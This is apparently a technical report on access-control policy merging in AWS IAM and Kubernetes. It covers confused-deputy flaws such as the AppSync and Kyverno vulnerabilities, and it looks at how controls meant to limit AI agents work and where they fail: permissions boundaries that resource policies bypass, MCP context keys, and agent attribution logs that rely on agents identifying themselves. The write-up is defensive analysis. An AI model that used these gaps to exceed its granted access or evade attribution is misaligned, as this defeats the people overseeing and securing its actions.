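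Allowed AMIs lets administrators choose approved image publishers for the whole account instead of relying on every script to specify an owner. If a script omits the owner, its search can return only images from approved publishers or from the account itself. But the setting is off by default, as AWS News' *Amazon EC2 introduces Allowed AMIs to enhance AMI governance* (2024) notes, so it doesn't protect customers who don't know about it. Administrators can turn it on across an entire organisation. In a single account they must set it separately for each AWS region, and it never restricts the account's own images, according to AWS's *GetAllowedImagesSettings*. An audit mode shows which images the list would exclude but doesn't block their use, according to AWS's *EnableAllowedImagesSettings*. AWS provides a separate command to find servers already started from unapproved images.

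The list controls which publishers a customer accepts, but not what those publishers call their images, so a careless search can still pick the wrong image from an approved account. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Allowed AMIs setting adds new parameters for enhanced AMI governance* (2025) announced four further criteria, including an image's creation date and its name. A name criterion can narrow the choice of images from trusted publishers. Without an owner criterion, it would offer little protection against the whoAMI flaw, since a stranger can give an image a matching name.

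## Amazon Web Services: adding policies together and acting for customers

The whoAMI flaw concerned which server image a script picked. AWS decides separately whether the script may start a server, by merging up to six kinds of policy, often from different authors. AWS services also act for many customers at once, so they can become confused deputies.

### How AWS reaches a decision

AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). Whoever makes a request is a *principal*, usually either a *user*, which has long-term credentials, or a *role*, which is a set of permissions that a person, program or service takes on for a limited time.

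| Policy | Attached to | Usual author | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | An account administrator or developer | Grants access |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a storage bucket | Whoever manages the resource | Grants access, including to other accounts |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | A central security team | Limits that user or role |
| Service control policy (SCP) | An account or group of accounts | The organisation that owns the accounts | Limits what principals in them can do |
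| Resource control policy (RCP) | An account or group of accounts | The same organisation | Limits access to resources in them |
| Session policy | One temporary session | The program that starts the session | Limits that session |

The four limiting policies also contain allow statements, but these set a maximum and grant nothing by themselves.

AWS begins by searching all the applicable policies for an *explicit deny*, a statement that denies the request, and one is enough to refuse it. If there is none, AWS still needs an allow. It calls the absence of both an *implicit deny*, which is default deny under another name, and exempts only the account's root user from it. For a role that uses a resource in its own account, the procedure in AWS (2025) amounts to this:

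allowed = no explicit deny AND RCP AND SCP AND (identity policy OR resource policy) AND boundary AND session policy

An unset limit counts as an allow. AWS therefore combines the two granting policies by union and the limits by intersection, and applies deny-overrides across all six. A role's *trust policy* (the resource policy that controls who may take on the role) and the policy on an encryption key are exceptions to the union, because each must itself allow the principal.

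### One request, in one account and in two

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* describes a user named Carlos. His identity policy allows him to do anything with a storage bucket named after his user name, and denies him access to every bucket with `log` in its name. The policy attached to that first bucket also allows him to do anything with it.

Carlos first tries to save a file to a different bucket, which holds his logs. AWS finds the deny in his identity policy and refuses without looking for an allow. He then tries the bucket that bears his name:

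1. No policy denies the request.
2. If the account belongs to an organisation, its RCPs and SCPs must allow the request. AWS attaches an RCP that allows everything and that nobody can remove, so in practice RCPs restrict access only through denies.
3. The bucket policy and the identity policy both allow the request. Either would have been enough.
4. Carlos has no boundary, and AWS saves the file.

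The deny in this example depends on the bucket's name, so it would also block a bucket called `catalog` and miss a bucket of logs called `audit-trail`.

AWS is wrong to describe the bucket policy as specifying that "only" Carlos can access the bucket. Under the rule on the same page, allowing Carlos doesn't deny anyone else, so another user in the account whose identity policy allows access to every bucket could read his files. AWS's mistake is the same as treating a list of allowed hosts as complete when another layer can add to it.

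When a request crosses accounts, however, AWS evaluates it once in the principal's account and once in the resource's account, and both evaluations must allow it. In an example from AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, Carlos uses a role in one account to reach a production bucket in another. The role's identity policy allows every operation on the files in the bucket. The bucket policy allows the role to read and write them but does not mention deletion, so Carlos cannot delete them.

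If the role and the bucket were in the same account, the same two policies would let him delete files, because the identity policy's allow would be enough. A policy's effect therefore depends on the accounts involved as well as its text. A company that moved the bucket into the role's account would change the permitted actions from the intersection of the two policies to their union, without editing either policy. Keeping sensitive data in a separate account is a fairly simple way to ensure that an agent's operator cannot open it alone.

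### A grant that the boundary does not limit

Permissions boundaries let an administrator delegate work without giving up control. In the usual arrangement, as AWS describes it, a central team lets developers create roles only if they attach a boundary the team wrote. Even if a developer then writes an overly generous identity policy, the boundary stops the role from accessing sensitive resources.

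AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives a longer example. María, an administrator, wants Zhang to create user accounts for her company. She writes a boundary for the new users that allows four services, including file storage and virtual servers, and lets users manage their own passwords. It explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and one production server. Zhang's own boundary lets him create a user only with María's boundary attached, so when he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. He then attaches it and creates an account for Nikhil. Zhang gives Nikhil full access to IAM, but the boundary still prevents Nikhil from creating users or editing his own policies.

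If someone adds Nikhil to the resource policy on the logs bucket, he still cannot use the bucket, because María's boundary explicitly denies access to it. But if someone adds him to the resource policy on a secret, such as a stored password, he can retrieve and decrypt the secret. María's boundary denies the service that stores secrets only implicitly, by leaving it out of the services it allows, and AWS says that "implicit denies in permissions boundaries do not limit resource-based policies."

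That is a statement of the rule more than a justification of it, though it does fit AWS's definition. A boundary sets "the maximum permissions that an identity-based policy can grant", so a grant from elsewhere is outside its scope. For a user whom a resource policy names directly, the decision is:

allowed = no explicit deny AND RCP AND SCP AND (resource policy OR (identity policy AND boundary))

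The boundary is now inside the brackets, where the resource policy can make it irrelevant, depending on how that policy identifies the principal.

| The resource policy grants access to | Does the boundary still need to allow the request? |
|---|---|
| A user, by name | No |
| A role, by name | Yes |
| One session of a role, by name | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that selects a role | No |

AWS's own explanation is easy to misread. It says that another user, Shirley, whose boundary covers three services, "can never perform operations in any other service". But under the rule for users given later on the same page, a resource policy in another service could let her perform operations there.

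If María meant her list of services to be complete, this is a failure of merge semantics. Every name is correct, and whoever manages the secret is entitled to share it. María could close the gap by explicitly denying everything outside her list. An SCP would also work, since it limits every request by the account's principals, but it covers the whole account. She would also need to consider Zhang, who cannot use file storage himself but can create users who can. AWS notes that María is effectively trusting him with that access.

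Boundaries can also result in too little access. If a resource policy denies everyone except a list of named principals, it also denies any listed user or role that has a boundary attached. AWS advises customers who use boundaries to write such rules another way.

### When a customer names another customer's role

Many companies hire outside vendors to monitor their AWS accounts. To grant a vendor access, a customer creates a role and writes a trust policy that allows the vendor's AWS account to assume the role. The customer then gives the vendor the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), an identifier that AWS does not treat as secret.

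AWS's *The confused deputy problem* illustrates the problem with a fictional vendor, Example Corp. A second customer learns or guesses the ARN of the first customer's role and gives it to Example Corp as its own. Example Corp's account is allowed to assume that role, so it does, and shows the second customer the first customer's resources. The ARN corresponds to the file name (SYSX)BILL in the Tymshare case.

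AWS's remedy is the *external ID*. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique value, say 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second, and sends that value whenever it takes on a role for the customer. The first customer adds a condition to its role's trust policy that requires 12345. If the second customer supplies the ARN of the first customer's role, Example Corp sends 67890 with the request, and AWS refuses it.

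The ID protects customers because Example Corp chooses which one to send, so a customer who knew that the other's ID was 12345 would gain nothing. For the same reason, AWS tells customers to get the ID from the vendor instead of inventing one. An earlier AWS post says the ID lets the party that takes on a role "assert the circumstances in which they are operating". This resembles Tymshare's system call for switching hats, except that a vendor can have a different hat for each customer. AWS can check that the request came from Example Corp's account and included 12345, but it relies on Example Corp to have matched the ID to the right customer. If the first customer leaves out the condition, the role accepts requests that Example Corp makes on anyone's behalf.

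AWS's own services can become confused deputies in the same way. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, can write its records to a bucket in another account if the bucket's policy allows it. Because CloudTrail acts for every AWS customer, a policy with no further conditions also lets a stranger who knows the bucket's name configure CloudTrail to send records from their own account to that bucket.

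For these cases, AWS services make requests that include information about the resource, account and organisation they are acting for. The bucket's owner can require particular values for these.

| Condition | What a match establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:SourceArn` | The service is acting for one particular resource, such as a single CloudTrail configuration | Who set up that resource |
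| `aws:SourceAccount` | It is acting for a particular account | Which resource or person in the account |
| `aws:SourceOrgPaths` | It is acting for an account in a particular part of an organisation | Which account |
| `aws:SourceOrgID` | It is acting for some account in a particular organisation | Which account |
| External ID | A vendor has stated which of its customers it is acting for | Whether the vendor is right |

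The source conditions are stronger evidence than an external ID because AWS supplies the values. But none of them shows that a person in the named account wanted this particular request. They also work only if each resource owner remembers to use them, and not every service supports them.

An organisation can instead apply the check centrally with an RCP. AWS's example denies AWS services access to the organisation's buckets unless they are acting for an account in the same organisation. Some service requests carry no source information, and the example exempts them so that legitimate integrations keep working. It recognises those requests by checking whether the source account is missing. If it checked for a missing organisation instead, it would also exempt requests made for a stranger whose account belongs to no organisation, which the policy is meant to block.

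### The AppSync flaw

In 2022, Datadog's researchers found a confused deputy vulnerability in AppSync, an AWS service for building APIs to data. A developer using AppSync creates a role with access to, for example, a database, and a trust policy that lets AppSync assume the role. AppSync is supposed to accept a role only from a customer in the same account as the role, and it enforced this by checking the account ID in the role's ARN.

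The check recognised only some spellings of the name of the field that contained the ARN. The part of AppSync that used the role accepted others as well, so a customer could use one of those spellings to supply a role from someone else's account, and AppSync would use it. AWS (2022) called this a "case-sensitivity parsing issue".

According to Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022), an attacker could have reached any resource, in any account, that was open to a role AppSync was allowed to assume. The attacker needed to know the role's ARN and could do no more than the role permitted. If the role served a customer database, the attacker might have been able to read all of it. Victims would have had trouble noticing, because their logs would have shown AppSync using a role it normally used.

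Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and fixed it on 6 September, and both companies disclosed it on 21 November. AWS said it had examined logs going back to the launch of AppSync and found that the only related activity was between accounts the researcher owned. It said no customers were affected or needed to take action.

The outcome could have been worse. The trust policy that Datadog gives as an example lets AppSync assume the role without specifying whom it must be acting for, so only AppSync's own check separated one customer from another. A source-account condition in the role's trust policy could have added a second check, if AppSync sent accurate source information with the request. Software that merges agent policies faces a similar risk if it validates a rule's label in one form and then looks up the rule by another. Converting each label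 to a single standard form before validation and lookup would prevent the mismatch.

### Error messages that name the policy

AWS has six kinds of policy, so working out why it refused a request can take a long time. Since 2021 its error messages have given the type of policy responsible, such as an SCP. In June 2025, AWS extended this to requests between accounts in one organisation for its storage service, S3 (*Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages*, 2025). Administrators still had to read through every SCP that might apply to find the one responsible.

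On 21 January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that access denied messages would also include the ARN of the policy that caused an explicit deny. The change covers all the policy types in the first table except resource policies, and does not affect how AWS makes decisions. AWS has rolled it out to its services gradually. S3 adopted it on 13 August, as Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) notes. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* says that the ARN appears only if the request comes from the policy's own account or organisation, and that the message does not reveal the policy's contents.

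This is useful for finding rules that are too strict. It is much less useful for finding rules that are too permissive, because a request that wrongly succeeds produces no error message. Nikhil would read the secret without learning which policy allowed it. An ARN also identifies only the policy, not the person who wrote the statement inside it.

### Separate limits for agents

An agent that works in AWS often borrows a developer's credentials, which carry permissions that the developer was trusted to use with judgment. In guidance from 2026, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whether through a mistake, a prompt injection or a compromised tool. Where customers control the agent's code, AWS recommends a session policy for each tool, so that a tool for reading files can only read. Otherwise it recommends special roles for agents, with boundaries attached.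 Both measures have the same gap that let Nikhil read the secret, because if a resource policy names an agent's session directly, neither the boundary nor the session policy limits that grant unless one of them contains an explicit deny.

A boundary on a role that a developer and an agent share would restrict the developer as much as the agent. AWS therefore introduced two context keys for requests that arrive through its managed Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. One key records that the request came through such a server, and the other records which server it was. A policy can then let a developer delete files but deny the same deletion when it comes through the server. AWS adds the keys itself, so the caller cannot forge them. Customers who run their own MCP servers can label sessions instead, but they must trust the server's code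 to apply the labels. The keys do not mark requests that an agent makes by other routes, and AWS recommends relying on the role's own permissions for those.

Along with introducing the new keys, AWS removed the separate permission that people had needed to use the AWS MCP Server, a change some customers could easily have missed. Administrators had been able to keep agents out by denying that permission. AWS presented the removal as a simplification, but according to its troubleshooting page, the old actions "no longer have any effect" in either allow or deny statements. Customers who used a deny to block the server must rewrite it with the new keys. The agent still cannot exceed the permissions of the credentials it uses. However, an administrator who wanted those permissions available to people and not to agents has lost that restriction without anyone editing the policy.

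AWS has also added controls that do not depend on the agent's code. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a policy feature for AgentCore, its service for running agents. The feature works outside the agent and blocks its unauthorised actions. Greenlight, which AWS previewed on 1 December 2026, converts rules written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce consistently. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that a rule can be enforced consistently and still be wrong.

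A related problem is telling agents and people apart in the logs. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for agents that run on engineers' laptops. It uses a recent AWS feature that carries details about the requester into CloudTrail's logs, so an administrator can see whether an engineer or an agent made a request, and in which agent session. The method relies on agents identifying themselves to the programs they start. Steele considers this reasonable because agents generally don't try to hide, but it makes the method better suited to routine auditing than to catching a subverted agent.

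At the same event in December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for agents. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that AWS compares a running program with an identity template before issuing it a short-lived credential. There are two kinds of credential: one lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours by default. Programs that once shared a role can now have their own credentials, and a stolen credential soon expires. KBY Technologies notes that an agent with its own identity but a broad role can still do everything the role allows.

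AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". This limit would not have stopped the payment in the earlier invoice example if the user was also allowed to make payments.

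## Kubernetes: controllers that act across namespaces

Kubernetes is software for running programs on a group of machines called a *cluster*. Teams often share a cluster, each working in its own *namespace*, which holds its programs and settings. A *role* grants permissions either in one namespace or across the whole cluster, so an administrator can give a team control of only its own namespace. Programs called *controllers* do much of the routine work by reading the objects that teams create and carrying out what those objects describe, such as starting a program or sending traffic to it. A controller logs in with a *service account*, an identity for software. Because the controller works for every team, its account often has rights in every namespace, much as an AWS service can reach the resources of many customers.

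Kubernetes has a safeguard against people granting rights they lack. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can create a role only if they already hold every permission in it, unless an administrator has specifically granted an exception. A similar rule applies to assigning roles. But teams also write many other kinds of object, and some of these can make a controller do things their author could not do directly. In the two cases below, no software checked whether the author had the right to do what the controller did.

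### Traffic forwarded into another team's namespace

Programs in Kubernetes run in *pods*, whose network addresses change as the cluster replaces them. A *Service* gives a set of pods a stable name, and an *EndpointSlice* lists the addresses currently behind that name. Older clusters use an object called Endpoints for the same purpose. A controller normally keeps the list up to date, but anyone with permission to edit it can enter addresses by hand. A load balancer, which receives traffic from outside the cluster, uses the list to decide where to send each request.

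Datadog Security Labs' *Unpatchable Vulnerabilities of Kubernetes* (2026) describes two teams that share a load balancer. Network rules block each team from connecting to the other's pods, but the load balancer has to reach both. If one team's list of destinations contains the other team's addresses, the load balancer forwards traffic to them, giving the first team access to an application the network rules were supposed to protect.

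The project's notice, Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2021-25740*, calls this a "confused deputy attack". The team is allowed to edit its own list but not to connect to the other team's pods. The load balancer is allowed to connect to them, and an address in a list, like Hardy's file name, conveys no permission of its own. A network rule on the receiving side may not stop the attack, because a rule that already allows traffic from the load balancer will also allow the traffic it forwards.

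The project rated the flaw Low, at 3.1 out of 10. An attacker would gain only network access to an application, and would first need to know its addresses. Clusters with a single tenant, or with a separate load balancer for each tenant, are at little risk.

The notice also calls it a "design flaw" that affects every version and says it cannot be completely fixed without changes that users would notice. Kubernetes deliberately lets people enter addresses by hand, and many networking tools depend on this. A load balancer that refused all such addresses would break those tools, and an address alone does not show whether the person who entered it was entitled to use it. In 2021 the project hoped to start a discussion about a long-term fix, but Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) says there will be no such fix. The flaw's public record had wrongly listed a fixed version, which could lead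 security scanners to pass clusters that were still exposed, so the project scheduled a correction for 1 June 2026.

The project did change who may edit the lists by default. Administrators usually give a team one of two standard roles, `edit` or `admin`, and in clusters created with version 1.22 or later, neither role includes that permission. Clusters upgraded from an older version keep it until an administrator removes it. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old roles covered both kinds of list or only the older Endpoints objects, so administrators of upgraded clusters need to check the roles directly.

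Each time the API server (the program that handles requests to read or change objects) starts, it adds any missing default permissions to the standard roles. This is meant to repair accidental changes, but it also restores permissions that an administrator removed on purpose. The 2021 notice therefore told administrators who removed the permission by hand to turn off automatic updates for the affected role as well. With updates off, the role would also miss any new permissions that later versions added.

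### Consent from the owner of the target

Teams have good reasons to send traffic across namespaces. A central team may manage the routes to everyone's applications, or a company may want to divide traffic between two versions of a program that different teams run. The Gateway API, a newer set of Kubernetes objects for directing traffic, supports this without relying on hand-written addresses. A *route* names the target Service and its namespace. The design proposal, *GEP-709*, adds a "handshake" in which the owners of both namespaces must agree to the reference. The target's owner agrees by publishing an object called a *ReferenceGrant*.

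Suppose one team runs an online shop in the namespace `shop`, and another runs a Service called `checkout` in the namespace `payments`. The shop team writes a route that sends customers to `checkout`. The payments team can then publish a grant whose *from* list accepts routes in `shop` and whose *to* list covers Services in `payments`.

| Situation | Does the route work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop team has written its route, and there is no grant | No | The payments team has not consented |
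| The payments team publishes its grant in `payments` | Yes | Both teams have agreed |
| The shop team publishes the grant in `shop` instead | No | A grant can open only resources in its own namespace |
| A third team writes the same route in `ads` | No | The payments team's grant accepts routes only from `shop` |
| The payments team deletes its grant | No | The software must check the reference again after any change |

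In the first row, the shop team sees an error for a missing grant. Gateway API's *ReferenceGrant* forbids the software to reveal whether `checkout` exists, because otherwise a team could use failed routes to find out what other teams are running.

The grant accepts every route in `shop`. The designers left route names out because requiring a certain name would give little protection, as in the whoAMI case: anyone who can write routes in `shop` can give one that name. A grant must also list each source namespace individually. The designers considered letting one entry select many namespaces, but thought it would encourage careless configurations.

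Grants from the two namespaces combine by intersection, as they do between two AWS accounts. Within `payments`, however, grants add up. The documentation presents this as an advantage, because grants that only add access can never conflict. But if one member of the payments team publishes a grant that is too broad, a colleague cannot narrow it by publishing another, so someone has to edit or delete the original.

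The protection therefore depends on who can write grants in the target's namespace. The designers considered recording consent in a note on the Service, which would have been shorter to write. They preferred a separate object partly because an administrator can then let a team edit its Services without also letting it open them to others.

The software may ignore ReferenceGrant if another mechanism limits references across namespaces just as effectively, but its documentation must say so. ReferenceGrant governs references by name, not the addresses in an endpoint list, so administrators who adopt the Gateway API still need to restrict who can edit those lists.

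Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.5* (2026) describes the release of 27 February 2026, which moved ReferenceGrant to version 1 and so ruled out breaking changes to it. The release also made *ListenerSets* stable. These let application teams add entry points, such as a new web address, to a gateway that a central team owns, and a controller merges all the contributions. The central team specifies which namespaces may contribute, so the owner again has to consent, but that consent can be very broad. The example in the announcement accepts every namespace in the cluster.

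### Policies that ran with Kyverno's identity

Kyverno is a policy engine for Kubernetes. It checks objects as people create or change them, and can reject or alter an object that breaks a policy. Some policies apply to the whole cluster, while *namespaced* policies belong to one namespace, and a team can write them for itself. A policy that needs information from elsewhere, such as a list of approved settings, can use `apiCall` to have Kyverno request it from the API server during evaluation.

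Kyverno sent those requests with its own service account and did not check that they stayed inside the policy's namespace. Someone who controlled a single namespace could therefore write a policy that made Kyverno read other teams' settings. NIST's *CVE-2026-22039 Detail* adds that such a policy could also make Kyverno write outside the namespace, for example by creating a cluster-wide policy. Only the permissions of Kyverno's account limited what it could read or write this way.

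*Kyverno Security Advisory* (Bugwadia, 2026) explains that a default installation let any namespace's administrator write these policies. That installation did not let Kyverno read Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, but companies often give Kyverno extra permissions. Bugwadia heads Nirmata, the company that created Kyverno, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

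GitLab's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026) rates the flaw Critical, at 9.9. MITRE's *Kyverno Cross-Namespace Privilege Escalation via Policy apiCall* (2026) gives a score of 10, although the standard formula produces 9.9 from the same set of ratings. The flaw affected all versions before 1.15.3, and versions from the first 1.16 test release to the last one before 1.16.3. Versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 fix it by stopping a namespaced policy from using `apiCall` to reach other namespaces or cluster-wide objects. Nirmata also supplied the fix to paying customers on versions as old as 1.12. For anyone who could not upgrade, Bugwadia recommended removing namespace administrators' permission to write policies.

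Kyverno and the load balancer had the same flaw. Each could read what a team's object specified and which namespace it came from, but neither limited its actions to what that team was allowed to do. The scores are far apart mainly because a load balancer can only pass on traffic, whereas Kyverno could read and change the objects that define the cluster.

Some hand-written addresses legitimately point outside their own namespace, so the Kubernetes project had no simple test that would reject only the harmful ones. But Kyverno's developers had a clear rule to enforce, because nobody meant a namespaced Kyverno policy to reach beyond its namespace.

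### A check for every feature

Kyverno's developers had a clear rule but had trouble enforcing it everywhere. The January fix covered `apiCall`, but policies had other ways to refer to objects, and each needed its own check.

| Published in 2026 | Feature that lacked the check | Affected versions | Repaired in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, CVE-2026-22039 | Requests to the API server | Before 1.15.3; 1.16 before 1.16.3 | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 | 9.9 |
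| April, CVE-2026-41068 | Reading stored settings | Up to 1.17.1 | 1.17.2 | 7.7 |
| July, CVE-2026-54523 | Creating objects from a newer type of policy | 1.18.0 and 1.18.1 | 1.18.2 | 9.6 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026) describes the April flaw as the result of an incomplete fix for the January one. The feature for loading settings accepted the name of any namespace, and Kyverno again used its own account to read from that namespace.

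In the July case, Kyverno checked that a policy was correctly written, but not that it stayed in its own namespace. Sharma (2026), in *Critical Kyverno Vulnerability*, warns that a tenant could have used the flaw to become an administrator of the entire cluster by making Kyverno create the object that assigns that role. Kubernetes has a safeguard that stops users from granting permissions they lack, but it might not have prevented this, because the API server checks the permissions of whoever sends the request, which here was Kyverno. Sharma advised administrators to treat permission to write this type of policy as close to full control of the cluster until they could upgrade.

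Nirmata's *v1.18* (2026), the release notes for the company's paid edition, lists further repairs to the check in October. In some cases the check and the request had interpreted the same address differently, so Kyverno could approve one destination and contact another. AppSync had a similar mismatch.

In version 1.18, Kyverno (2026) reduced the need for a check by blocking namespaced policies from calling outside web services unless an administrator enables those calls. The same version contained the July flaw.

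A more general fix would be to change the identity that Kyverno uses. Kubernetes can limit a service account to one namespace. If Kyverno used such an account for each namespaced policy's requests, the API server would refuse anything outside the namespace, even when a new feature lacked its own check. This would require an extra account for every namespace with its own policies, and Kyverno would still have to pick the right account for each request, as a Tymshare program had to when it switched between authorities.

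Software that merges an agent's access rules is in much the same position as Kyverno. Every namespaced policy is stored in the namespace it belongs to, so Kyverno always had a record of which team the policy came from, but the code that sent the requests did not use that record.

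## Kubernetes: roles and network rules that add up

In the load balancer and Kyverno cases, a controller used its own authority on behalf of a team that lacked it. Kubernetes can also give someone too much access when every controller works as intended, because it merges most permissions by adding them together.

### Access as a sum of roles

A role has no effect until a *binding* assigns it to a user, a group or a service account. Roles contain only allow rules, so a person's access is the union of every role assigned to them or to their groups. Assigning a stricter role doesn't remove any access. To remove a permission, an administrator has to find every binding that grants it.

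The union can also include permissions from outside the role system. The Kubernetes documentation describes clusters that keep an older authorisation system running while they move to roles. The API server accepts a request if either system allows it. Older clusters often gave every service account full access, so even carefully written roles don't restrict those accounts until an administrator turns the old system off.

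Bindings identify users and groups by plain-text names. Kubernetes reserves names that begin with `system:` for its own use, but relies on administrators to make sure their login system never issues one. A user given such a name could receive access meant for part of Kubernetes itself.

### Roles that collect rules from other roles

The author of an *aggregated* cluster role specifies a label instead of listing permissions. A controller finds every cluster role with that label and copies its rules into the aggregated role. In Kubernetes' example, a role called `monitoring` starts empty. Someone then creates another role with the matching label and permission to read Services, pods and EndpointSlices. Everyone who holds `monitoring` can now read those objects. The controller overwrites any rules that an administrator types directly into the aggregated role.

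The standard roles `admin`, `edit` and `view` work this way, which is convenient when a company adds a new type of object to its cluster. One labelled role lets everyone who has `view` see the new objects, and nobody has to edit bindings. But the person who gave `view` to a contractor a year earlier takes no part in the decision, and the contractor's binding looks the same as before.

Kubernetes does not let users change which role an existing binding refers to. They must delete the binding and create another, partly so that they check whether everyone on its list should have the new role. Aggregation does not trigger this safeguard because it changes what the role contains.

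### What the escalation checks cover

Kubernetes stops people from writing or assigning roles with permissions they don't already have at the same scope. For example, someone who can list Secrets in only one namespace cannot create a cluster role that allows listing them everywhere. An administrator can grant exceptions through two permissions, `escalate` for writing roles and `bind` for assigning them. The administrator can limit `bind` to particular roles, so a team leader could assign the `edit` role in one namespace without having that role's permissions. The API server enforces these checks even in clusters that do not use roles for authorisation.

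When someone creates a labelled role, Kubernetes checks that they hold the role's permissions across the cluster, but not whether everyone who will receive those permissions through aggregation should have them.

They also do not stop someone from using an account that already has more access. The `edit` role does not let its holder see or change roles, but it does let them read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace, which gives them whatever access those accounts have. Kubernetes leaves Secrets out of the `view` role for this reason.

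This kind of check suits people who grant access they already have. It would not work for an agent that proposes rules, because the agent usually requests access it lacks. The software would have to check the approver's authority instead.

### Network policies without a deny

A standard NetworkPolicy selects some of the pods in its namespace and lists the connections they may accept or open. A pod that no policy selects can connect to anything. Once any policies select it for incoming traffic, the pod accepts only connections that at least one of them lists. Traffic from the machine the pod runs on always gets through. Outgoing traffic follows the same rule about lists. The first policy that selects a pod for incoming or outgoing traffic therefore narrows its access for that kind of traffic, and later ones can only widen it or leave it unchanged.

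Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states, "Network policies do not conflict; they are additive." The software can read them in any order with the same result, and a team can add a policy without breaking a connection that another policy allows. The design also reflects its intended users. According to the Network Policy API's *API Object Overview*, Kubernetes designed the resource only for application developers, who mainly need to list the connections their own programs use.

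The disadvantage is that if anyone adds a policy to the namespace that allows all incoming connections, no other NetworkPolicy, however narrow, can block any of them. As of version 1.36, Kubernetes still listed explicit denies among the features NetworkPolicy lacks.

Policies at the two ends of a connection combine by intersection, so both the sender's and the receiver's must allow the connection. A team can therefore protect its pods from a sender whose policies are too permissive, but only if it has written a policy for those pods.

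Rules can also add up within a single policy, where this is easy to overlook. One entry can require a caller to come from a certain namespace and have a certain label. One extra hyphen in the file splits the same lines into two entries, and a caller then needs to satisfy only one of them. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a command that shows how Kubernetes has interpreted the policy.

### Tiers for administrators

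Administrators who run a cluster for many teams need some rules that the teams cannot undo. A Kubernetes working group first created two resources for this, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy. The Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) announced that the group had merged them into ClusterNetworkPolicy. Each ClusterNetworkPolicy belongs to one of two tiers, and the software checks one tier before the teams' own policies and the other after them.

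| Order | Tier | Usual author | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admin | Cluster administrators | Accepts or denies traffic, and teams cannot override the result |
| 2 | NetworkPolicy | Teams | Allows the listed connections and refuses all others to or from the selected pods |
| 3 | Baseline | Cluster administrators | Applies to pods that no NetworkPolicy selects |
| 4 | Default | Nobody | Allows everything |

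Within the Admin and Baseline tiers, the first matching rule applies. The software checks policies in order of priority number, from 0 to 1,000, and checks the rules in each policy from top to bottom. Accept and Deny are final. A third action, Pass, skips the rest of the tier, so an administrator can leave some decisions to the teams.

Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* gives an example with two teams, alpha and beta. A policy with priority 10 lets beta's monitoring software connect to alpha's pods and denies all other traffic from beta. A second policy, with priority 50, accepts all traffic from beta, but it has no effect because the policy with the lower number applies first and already covers all of that traffic. If someone swapped the two numbers, all of beta's traffic would get through. When two policies have the same priority, the Network Policy API's design proposal,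 *NPEP-285*, lets the software apply either one and warns that users cannot reliably predict which.

One step in Google Cloud's account of the tiers is misleading. In that account, traffic that matches no NetworkPolicy rule passes to the Baseline tier and is allowed if it matches no rule there either. This is right for pods that no NetworkPolicy selects, but if a NetworkPolicy does select a pod, the standard behaviour is to refuse any traffic its rules don't allow in the NetworkPolicy tier. A reader who followed Google Cloud's steps literally would conclude that a team's default-deny policy had no effect.

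An Accept in the Admin tier also overrides a team's stricter rule. The designers intended this, for example to keep teams from accidentally cutting their pods off from the service that looks up network names. Like administrators' rules in Gemini CLI, the Admin tier upholds the administrator's decision even when the team's rule is safer.

The policy's author fills in the tier field, so its value does not prove that the author is an administrator. The design proposal notes that developers with the right permissions can create "admin" policies, which is one reason the group dropped "Admin" from the resource's name. The merger may have made those permissions harder to divide. Kubernetes roles grant access by type of object, so an administrator could once let someone write baseline policies but not admin ones. Both are now the same type, and roles cannot restrict access based on a field inside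 the object, so separating them requires an additional check when someone creates the policy.

ClusterNetworkPolicy was still an alpha resource in 2026. Seetharaman (2026) announced its first release on 2 June in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* and gave a target of around November for a beta version. The beta does not appear to have been released by early December. Until it is, the project may still remove the resource or make incompatible changes to it, according to the Network Policy API's *Versioning*. Google's Kubernetes service has offered the resource in preview since August (Mitchell (2026), *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*). Cilium, a widely used networking and security program for Kubernetes, added support in version 1.20 on 30 July (Vibert and Chaiehloudj (2026), *Cilium 1.20*).

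Cilium also has its own cluster-wide policies, which its *Network Policy* places in the middle tier with the teams' policies. If an administrator moves only some of these policies to the new format, a new Accept in the Admin tier could override an old cluster-wide deny. Support for the new resource is off by default, and Cilium warns that combining several policy types can allow traffic by mistake.

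### A broad deny that Cilium could ignore

Cilium's own policies include denies, and a deny should override any allow. In October 2024, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-47825, that could make Cilium ignore a deny for a range of addresses. Three conditions had to hold, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-47825* (2024):

1. The deny covered more than a single address.
2. Another rule referred to a narrower range, either directly or through a domain name.
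3. The policy with the narrower rule also allowed traffic to "all" destinations, or used an option that stops a policy from turning on default deny.

In the advisory's example, a cluster-wide policy denies outgoing traffic to 1.0.0.0/8, the roughly 16.8 million addresses that begin with 1. A policy in one namespace allows traffic to 1.1.1.2 and to all destinations.

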